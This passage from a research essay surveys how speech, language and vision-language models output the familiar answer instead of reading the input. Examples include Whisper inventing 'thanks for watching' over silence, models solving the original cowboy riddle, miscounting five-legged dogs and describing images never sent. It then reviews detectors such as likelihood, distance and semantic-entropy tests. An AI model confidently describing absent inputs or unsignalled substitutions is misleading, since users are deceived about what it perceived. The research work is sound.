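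Most of these inventions don't look like projection. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in one run and one about egg wash in the next. Both additions continue the words as a recipe, as a language model might. Only 8% of the transcripts with invented text contained what the researchers call false authority, such as a website link or "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a sentence about Cinderella.

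That 8% may be too low. Koenecke and colleagues ran each recording through Whisper twice and looked for transcripts that differed, so they would have missed recordings where Whisper invented the same text, such as "Thank you for watching!", both times.

Silence seems to be one cause of the invented text. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. On average, 41% of a recording contained no voice when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% when the speaker didn't. Recordings with more words also had more invented text, so silence isn't the only cause.

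### "Thanks for watching"

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran 301,317 recordings without speech (noises, animals, machines and silence) through Whisper large-v3. It produced text for 40.3% of them. The ten most common outputs made up half of the invented transcripts. Some of the outputs are listed below, with a score for how probable each is under a language model built from Wikipedia (lower means less probable).

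| Invented text | Share of invented transcripts | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% | −9.2 |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% | −13.3 |
| so | 3.8% | −7.8 |
| the | 2.5% | −6.7 |
| meow | 0.5% | −9.9 |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% | −31.1 |

OpenAI has not published Whisper's training data, so outsiders can't count how often these phrases occur in it. Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos, but those transcripts were for training GPT-4 and don't show what Whisper was trained on.

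The phrases themselves are better evidence, especially the subtitle credit. Amara is a website where volunteers write subtitles, and people hardly ever say its credit line aloud. Whisper must have learned it from subtitle files, as Barański and colleagues also conclude. Whisper also invented "Thanks for watching" four times as often as "the", although the phrase is much less probable in ordinary writing. The size of that gap in probability means little, because longer phrases tend to get lower probabilities and Wikipedia isn't speech.

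Lines like "thanks for watching" often appear over closing music or silence, so Whisper's training data may have paired many different sounds with the same few sentences, as in the third row of the translation experiment. If so, noise wasn't an entirely unfamiliar input, and "thanks for watching" was sometimes the transcript Whisper was trained to produce for it. Nobody has tested this by retraining Whisper without these lines.

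"Thank you" and "so" are weaker evidence of a link to subtitles, since people often say them. "Meow" isn't projection if a cat can be heard in the recording.

Two of the other experiments support the idea that Whisper falls back on common text. Barański and colleagues cut or looped 200 recordings to different lengths. At most 31% of the inventions matched Whisper's output for the original recording, so the sound alone didn't determine the text. When the recordings lasted 1 or 30 seconds, about 84% of the inventions were among the 30 most common, compared with 47% at 10 seconds.

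They also added noise to speech recordings and varied the width of the beam search. As the beam grew from one candidate to five, the share of transcripts with a known stock phrase rose from about 5% to 15%, while the share with repeated text stayed at about 15%. Searching more thoroughly for the most probable transcript therefore produced more stock phrases, much as a model that always picks the more likely animal produces too many dogs.

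Because the invented text is repetitive, deleting anything that matches a list of known phrases and loops works fairly well. In another test with added noise, this reduced the word error rate from 105% to 17% (the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors). Removing the parts without speech before transcription reduced the rate to 8%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. However, the list can't include "thank you", because that would also delete it where a speaker really said it.

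### Training Whisper to return nothing

A recording without speech, such as a dog barking, should produce an empty transcript. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper to output nothing for such recordings, much as developers train chatbots to answer "I don't know". Before this training, Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of 8,732 clips of city sounds, and for 55% of the clips it wrote "so". The 99.97% rate is far above the 40% that Barański and colleagues found, partly because Wang and colleagues counted any output, while the earlier study counted only output containing a letter or number. The clips and settings also differed.

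Conformer-CTC, a different type of recognizer, produced text for only 13.5% of the same clips. CTC models label each short slice of sound and can label a slice "blank", so they have a built-in way to output nothing.

Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, which draw information from the tokens already written. Wang and colleagues switched the heads off one at a time and found three that contributed most to the invented text. They then finetuned only those three on 105 hours of noise and music labelled with empty transcripts. To measure any loss of accuracy on speech, they used LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings with an easier and a harder part.

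| Version of Whisper | City sounds given text | Word errors, easier speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads finetuned | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder finetuned | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, training could change too much of the model. Every training example had an empty transcript, so the optimal constant solution was to return nothing, and the model's word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. When training could change only three heads, the model kept almost all of its accuracy.

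Wang and colleagues measured the small loss of accuracy on recordings of people reading books aloud. They didn't test faint or halting speech, where a model that has learned to output nothing might drop real words. They also didn't test recordings that mix speech with long pauses, like those of the people with aphasia.

For many recordings without speech, Whisper's encoder may retain the information the model needs to output no text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) detected hallucinations from the encoder's activity, before the decoder wrote anything. By adjusting that activity, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings that got text from 87% to 27% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

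### Newer speech recognizers

Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced none from the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services.

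Speech recognizers from developers other than OpenAI also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognizers on recordings of noise, where the correct output was no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29%. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the audio is, did so for 4.5%. These rates don't show whether the recognizers favour the same phrases as Whisper.

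Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that it still produces sentences when the audio contains no speech. The paper warns that this defect can spread to models trained on Whisper's transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper. Filtering those transcripts can limit the spread. Distil-Whisper's developers trained it only on the Whisper transcripts that best matched existing ones, and Wang and colleagues note that it hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

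## Language and vision-language models: the usual answer to an altered question

Whisper invents text when a recording contains no words, but chatbots can answer incorrectly even when the input is clear, if it closely resembles something famous. To test for this, researchers take a well-known riddle, puzzle or picture, change one detail that decides the answer, and check whether the model still gives the answer to the original.

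An altered riddle is close to the training data, unlike the sketches and blurred faces in the experiments on image classifiers. It is almost identical to a text that appears on many websites, and the model may answer that text instead. The original version is the dominant class here, and the altered version is rare or absent in the training data.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This seems impossible because three days after a Friday is a Monday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday.

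Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed one word, so that the cowboy rides out on Monday. The right answer is now that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model that answers with a horse named Friday is solving the original riddle. The horse doesn't explain the altered story, because by the same reading the cowboy would need a second horse named Monday to ride out on.

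The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave 100 people six riddles each.

| | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors relied on a trick that the riddle no longer contained. This figure counts any trick, so it may include some answers that differ from the original riddle's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the altered riddles literally, but every other model used a trick in more than a third of its answers. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to the way many people use these models.

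To test whether memorization played a part, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is similar to changing the training mix and observing how the errors change, but the researchers didn't control the training data, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

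*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave an early general account of such errors. Language models learn to predict the next word, so they tend to be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. One of the paper's examples is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but a model may decode an ordinary sentence correctly and turn an odd one into something more ordinary.

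The odds calculation for blurred cats and dogs also applies to the cowboy riddle. If everything before the last word makes the horse 50 times as likely as the plain answer, "Monday" has to favour the plain answer by more than 50 to 1 for that answer to come out ahead. A blurred picture may not contain evidence that strong, but "Monday" is legible and enough to determine the answer, so a model that gets this riddle wrong has failed to use evidence it had.

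### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, ran the same kind of test with pictures. They tested five vision-language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), which take an image and a question and answer in text. They showed the models altered images, including animals with an extra leg, an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and flags with a star or stripe too many or too few. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

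On unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17%.

| Altered picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
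| Optical illusions (half of them unaltered) | 50.9% |

The perfect score on the originals doesn't prove that the models used the pictures, because a model that ignored them and recalled that dogs have four legs would also get every ordinary dog right. Low accuracy on the altered pictures doesn't prove projection either, because a model with poor vision would miscount legs too.

The share of errors that equal the usual answer distinguishes the two explanations. Shown a five-legged dog, a model that projects would nearly always report four legs, while a model that simply miscounts might report six about as often as four. If the miscounting model were always off by one, about half of its errors would match the usual answer by chance, and fewer would if it made bigger mistakes.

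Vo and colleagues give a slightly different figure, the share of all answers that equal the usual one, which was 75.7%. To get the share of errors, we have to divide by the share of answers that were wrong:

share of errors = usual answers / (1 − accuracy).

For the animals, logos, flags, chessboards and game boards together, the result is about 90%, far more than miscounting would produce. For the grids it is 56%, which is not much more than half. The researchers invented the grids for this test, so the usual answer there comes from the neighbouring cells and not from anything the models saw in training. (The illusions don't help, because their questions allow only yes or no, so every wrong answer to an altered illusion is the usual one.)

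Undercounting could still explain some of the animal results, since a model that overlooks a thin fifth leg will report four. But it can't explain why models gave the usual count for a board with a missing row, because that count is too high. The researchers removed lines from some game boards and added lines to others, and accuracy was about as low as on animals.

Vo and colleagues also found direct evidence that the models' vision was good enough. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time. The leg count was therefore available early in processing but had little effect on the answer. When the researchers removed the background, which made the subject harder to recognize but no harder to count, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of usual answers fell from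 76% to 35%. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped.

The image generators the researchers used to make the test had a similar problem. When asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

### Reasoning that leads back to the original

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that these steps often made the models more likely to miss a changed detail, rather than less. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that looked like classics but had simple answers. One puzzle resembled the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, but stated that the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number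 never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

Some models can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The table shows the share of altered puzzles they solved.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
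| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

The effect is common but not universal. Gemini showed no loss, and in another pair, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38%, against 30% for the ordinary model it was compared with.

The models that did worse may still have interpreted the puzzles correctly. Jang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the start of each response reflected the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B's responses did so in 96% of attempts with reasoning on and 84% with reasoning off. They usually reflected the change at first, but the reasoning then led back to the familiar solution.

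Limiting reasoning doesn't help on every problem. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 51%. But its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%, because those require long calculations.

Vo and colleagues found that longer reasoning also had mixed effects on answers about the altered pictures. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The share of usual answers kept falling even as accuracy declined, so the additional errors were of other kinds.

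### Pictures that nobody sent

A more extreme alteration is to remove the picture and keep the question. The model should then abstain or ask for the image. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that when the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

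In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from models of the same generation. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to street scenes, and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmarks commonly add, most of the models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

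The 60% and OpenAI's 9% are averages over different models and images. OpenAI tested one reasoning model on charts, after training it on similar cases. Asadi and colleagues averaged over many kinds of image and several companies' models, including versions with reasoning turned down or off. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to notice missing charts but not all missing images, though the published figures don't show whether it did.

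Checking whether the answers are right would often miss the problem. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they received no images, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. Asadi and colleagues also finetuned a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average without the images.

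Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that the usual training loss does little to prevent this. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. With cross-entropy, the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures how uncertain the answer is, given what follows the bar. The difference is therefore the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the training questions ask how many legs a dog has, 999 dogs in 1,000 have four legs, one has three, and the picture always shows the number clearly. Using the picture then lowers the average loss by only

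−0.999 ln 0.999 − 0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.008.

If half the dogs had three legs, counting legs would lower the loss by 0.69, almost 90 times as much. The same calculation may help explain the results for five-legged dogs, because a model can get nearly the lowest possible loss on ordinary animals without counting their legs.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing picture, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it had received the most likely picture for the question. In symbols,

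P(a | q, no image) ≈ P(a | q, v*),

where v* is the image that the training data make most probable for question q. This is a hypothesis about what models do, and the paper doesn't observe such a picture inside them.

The hypothesis fits a result from Asadi and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of skin, without supplying the image. They asked 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was one of the most frequent answers, but the model named a disease far more often, and the common ones included heart attacks and melanoma. Although most people's skin doesn't have a melanoma, the pictures that people publish with a medical question attached probably show disease more often than not, so disease may be the dominant class in the relevant training data. The reconstruction models that faded tumours had trained only on healthy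 brains, and they erred towards healthy images instead.

Ahmed and colleagues also finetuned ten models to decline when the image was blank or didn't match the question. The share of such inputs that got a confident answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a mismatched image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. Finetuning also made models sometimes decline when the image was valid, which happened with 3.5% to 25% of valid images in four training runs of one model.

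### The models of late 2026

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures, arranged in groups of four close variants. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row.

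| Model | Right on a single try | Right on a whole group, four times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions.

Across all 18 models, 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, while 73% came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Answering a familiar question instead of the one asked therefore accounts for a small part of the remaining errors on this exam. A language model sorted the errors, and the 8% isn't broken down by model. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers in only 2.2% of its attempts, so this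 failure would be rare for that model on this exam even if it caused all of them.

But the 8% is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models fail on altered questions. If only a few of the 544 questions were altered classics, a model could fail most of them and still score above 95%. The exam also doesn't repeat the tests with five-legged animals, so it can't show how far the 17% average has risen.

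Poor vision can also look like projection. Kelly and colleagues found that 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, with a count off by one or a single wrong element. If a dog has five legs, a model that miscounts by one may answer four, which is also the usual answer. Pictures with two or three extra legs would better separate miscounting from projection. Agreement between models doesn't prove projection either, because the models may just have trouble seeing the same thing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, traced 53% of 8,573 failures to perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

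The harm from longer reasoning also looks less general than it did in 2025. One exam category tests instructions that go against what a model would naturally write. On those questions, high reasoning effort raised the share of groups that models got right every time by an average of 28.5 points over low effort. The gain was only 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures. Jang and colleagues used different puzzles, so the newer models might still override the condition that the rabbits are infertile.

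### Would a person do better, and is the model always wrong?

People also answer the question they expected. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty. Vo and colleagues report that people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the altered pictures, much better than the models they tested.

In the riddle experiment, people solved 80.5% of the altered versions and the models only 50.7%, but the comparison favors people. Fascendini and colleagues excluded 8 of 600 answers because the participants already knew the riddle, and the remaining participants solved only half of the originals. Most of them probably had no memorized answer to mislead them. A fairer comparison would use people who know the cowboy riddle by heart and read the altered version quickly.

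Another objection is that the usual answer may be what the user wants. Suppose 10,000 people type the cowboy riddle, and 20 write "Monday" by mistake while one writes it on purpose. A chatbot that gives the usual answer about the horse would satisfy 20 of those 21. Researchers send only the deliberate version, so their tests would penalize a model for a guess that works well with real users. The link between memory and errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because someone who knows the original well is also more likely to spot what looks like a slip.

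Jang and colleagues found that some reasoning models treated altered conditions as typing errors or bad translations. They tried adding statements that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. Depending on the wording, this raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 73% on the originals. Suspected typing errors may therefore account for some of the failures, but the model often returned to the familiar solution even with the added statement.

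The typing-error defence is also weaker for some items than for others. A user might type the wrong day of the week, but is unlikely to write "permanently infertile" by accident. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model dismissed that statement as a typo. Some altered riddles have more than one sensible answer, so Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer. The models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. The pictures have no text to correct. A photograph of a five-legged dog may be strange, but someone who asks how many legs the dog has wants to know about the dog in the picture.

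Even when a typing error is likely, a model could answer the question as written and mention the familiar version instead of silently correcting the error. It could reply that Monday is three days after Friday, and add that in the well-known riddle the cowboy leaves on Friday and the answer is that his horse is named Friday. This would help the user whether or not the wording was a mistake.

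## Detecting the failure: likelihoods, round-trip checks and repeated samples

One way to catch a wrong output is to check whether the input is unusual. Some generative models can calculate a likelihood for any input, which is how probable the input is given what the model learned in training. A program could then refuse any input whose likelihood fell below a threshold.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers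 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that rejected the least probable images would therefore have rejected the animals and vehicles first.

Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models didn't help. The effect runs in one direction only. A Glow model trained on house numbers assigned higher likelihoods to them than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

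### Why house numbers seem so probable

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to simple pixel statistics. House-number photographs have about the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, and the model gives high likelihoods to pictures close to the average. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension (lower is more likely).

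Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number. A biased coin shows how an outcome can be more probable than any other and still almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads, so nearly every run has close to 75 heads. Information theorists call such sequences the typical set.

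In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same group proposed that house numbers are like the 100 heads, and that a detector should reject inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For a group of M inputs, their test calculates

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images, and flags the group if the result exceeds a threshold. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every group of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar groups. But users usually submit one picture at a time. The test also can't work when the two likelihoods coincide, as they did when Glow trained on celebrity faces and received CIFAR-10 pictures.

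Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation. Nobody would expect a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, however large, so a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero. They attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the model, which can be tiny. Suppose the training distribution consists of a million equally probable images, and there are 10,000 images of another kind. If the model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the second kind, each of those images gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each image of the first kind. The model would still generate the right kind 99% of the time. If there were only 100 images of the second kind, an error of 0.01% would be enough.

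Zhang and colleagues also show that the typical set's boundary is arbitrary. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. Their argument has experimental support too, because a model they trained to lower the likelihood of outside images still gave familiar images high likelihoods, so the original failure was avoidable. But this training needs examples of the outside images, and the claim that house numbers are impossible under the true distribution can't be tested.

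Better likelihoods might still not reveal projection. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that an image's class carries at most log₂ C bits of information, where C is the number of classes. For ten classes that is 3.3 bits, while encoding a whole CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000, so a cat labelled "dog" is a normal image with an error of a few bits. When they gave their models test images with the right label and then with the most plausible wrong one, the likelihoods overlapped too much for the wrong labels to stand out. Checking the output's likelihood is even less promising, because a projected output by definition resembles the most common training examples.

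### Distance from the training data

Perplexity, a similar score for language models, is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words it wrote. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested it on a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. Perplexity was usually lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, so the model seemed more certain about the unfamiliar ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The researchers don't report how often that sentence occurs in the training data, but the words of a stock phrase are easy to predict from one another, which would keep perplexity low.

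Their alternative measures how far an input is from the training data inside the model. The encoder turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, and averaging these lists gives one list z, called an embedding, for the whole text. Ren and colleagues calculated the average μ of the training embeddings and a matrix Σ that records how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

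MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Dividing by the variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training embeddings vary less. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a text that is 10 units off adds 1 to the distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. Ren and colleagues then subtract the text's distance from a broad collection of web text to get the relative distance, which is high when a text looks more like the general web than like the training data. They also calculate the relative distance for the outputs.

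The table shows some results as AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Relative distance is measured on the output for summaries and on the input for translation, since those worked better overall for each task.

| Task and unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
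| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.85 | above 0.99 |
| English to French: medical texts | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| English to French: Koran | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| English to French: subtitles | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| English to French: legal texts | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Every method missed the legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. This did little harm, because the model translated them well.

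A system that declines every unfamiliar input would lose such good outputs, so Ren and colleagues also tried to predict quality. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how well each score's ranking of the summaries matched the ratings, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. Across all the sources, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for distance and 0.42 for the two combined. Declining the texts with the worst combined scores removed the chat dialogues and Reddit stories first and raised the average quality of the rest. On BBC articles alone, though, the correlation for distance was only 0.05, so distance can help detect unfamiliar texts but is almost no help in predicting which familiar inputs will go wrong.

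### Checking the output against the input

Another approach is to reverse the process and compare the result with the input. An upsampled picture should match the original when shrunk, and a translated scan should match its source when translated back. A mismatch means there is an error, but a matching output may still be wrong, because many outputs can lead back to the same input. A white face can shrink to the same pixels as a Black one, which is why wrong faces could pass PULSE's own check. In image translation, the return generator can also rebuild the source from a faint pattern hidden in the output, even when the output is wrong.

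A return program trained separately wouldn't have learned to read the hidden pattern. But it would also fail to restore the photograph from a correct map, because a correct map doesn't show the colour of every roof. A mismatch would no longer prove that the map was wrong.

A more direct test for projection compares class labels before and after generation. One classifier labels the input, another labels the output, and the system flags any change. This suits tasks like scan translation, where the input is clear enough to label. For blurred faces, developers have to blur sharp photographs of known people, so the comparison can test a program before release but can't check a stranger's blurred photo.

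Label errors limit what the comparison can show about a single image. If both classifiers are right 80% of the time, like the tumour classifier in the CycleGAN experiments, and make independent mistakes, their labels agree on a correctly translated scan with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so 32% of correct translations would raise a false alarm. If 5% of translations lose or gain a tumour, about nine in ten alarms would be false. With classifiers that are right 95% of the time, about two in three alarms would still be false. Totals over many images are more useful, since a full column in the class-confusion table stands out even when some labels are wrong.

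### Taking the input away

If a model gives the same answer with and without its input, it probably isn't using the input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this idea to define a label for whether a model's answer to a question about an image depends on the image. The label comes from comparing M(x, q), the model's answer to question q about image x, with M(∅, q), its answer to q with no image.

The comparison doesn't show whether the answer is right. If one dog in 1,000 has three legs, as in the earlier example, and the model always answers "four", rejecting every answer that stays the same would discard 999 correct answers to catch one mistake. The test is therefore most useful on pictures chosen so that the usual answer is wrong, like those of the five-legged dogs.

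A model may learn to recognize a blank image without learning to use real ones, so Ahmed and colleagues also swapped in real images that didn't match the question.

Reading the model's explanation can't replace these tests. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details in a model's reasoning with an image and without one.

A nearly empty input reveals the default output of an image generator or speech recognizer, as the averaged faces did for PULSE and recordings of noise did for Whisper.

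A separate model can also check whether the image is relevant to the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and text match, and tracked the match through its layers. On 19,004 questions with related, unrelated or blank images, 14 vision-language models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. Withholding answers that failed the check reduced the rate to 7.5%. But a picture of a five-legged dog is relevant to a question about a dog's legs, so it would probably pass this check.

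### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the second time. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a widely used test based on this. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using another model. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
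3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, this is the share of answers in each group.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. For example, it treated the model as uncertain when one answer gave the full date of a television launch and another gave only the year.

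The limitation that matters for projection is easiest to see in an example. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | five dates, twice each | 1.61 | no |
| Legs on a five-legged dog | "four" every time | 0 | no |
| Legs on an ordinary dog | "four" every time | 0 | yes |

The test detects the birthday case but doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

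Repeated samples can miss projection even when it is incomplete, because every draw may happen to belong to the dominant class, which makes the model look certain. This is more likely the more dominant the class is. Suppose a picture contains no information about the animal, and a perfect posterior sampler draws dogs 80% of the time. Ten draws will all be dogs in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of cases. If one class makes up 97% of the outputs, as white faces did in the test with averaged faces, ten draws will all belong to it 74% of the time.

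Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on real questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 further samples meant the same as the original wrong answer. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much less common, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on science questions.

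| Detector | Errors that vary | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of variation. The decline of the other methods is more informative, because it suggests that self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers inside the model.

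The second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. Projection may be an exception, since models trained on much the same web pages can have the same dominant class. In the tests with altered animals and logos, all five vision-language models tended to give the usual answer, so asking a second one would often have confirmed the mistake.

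### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, so it needs no repeated samples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them. For each token i, the simplest probe calculates

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b),

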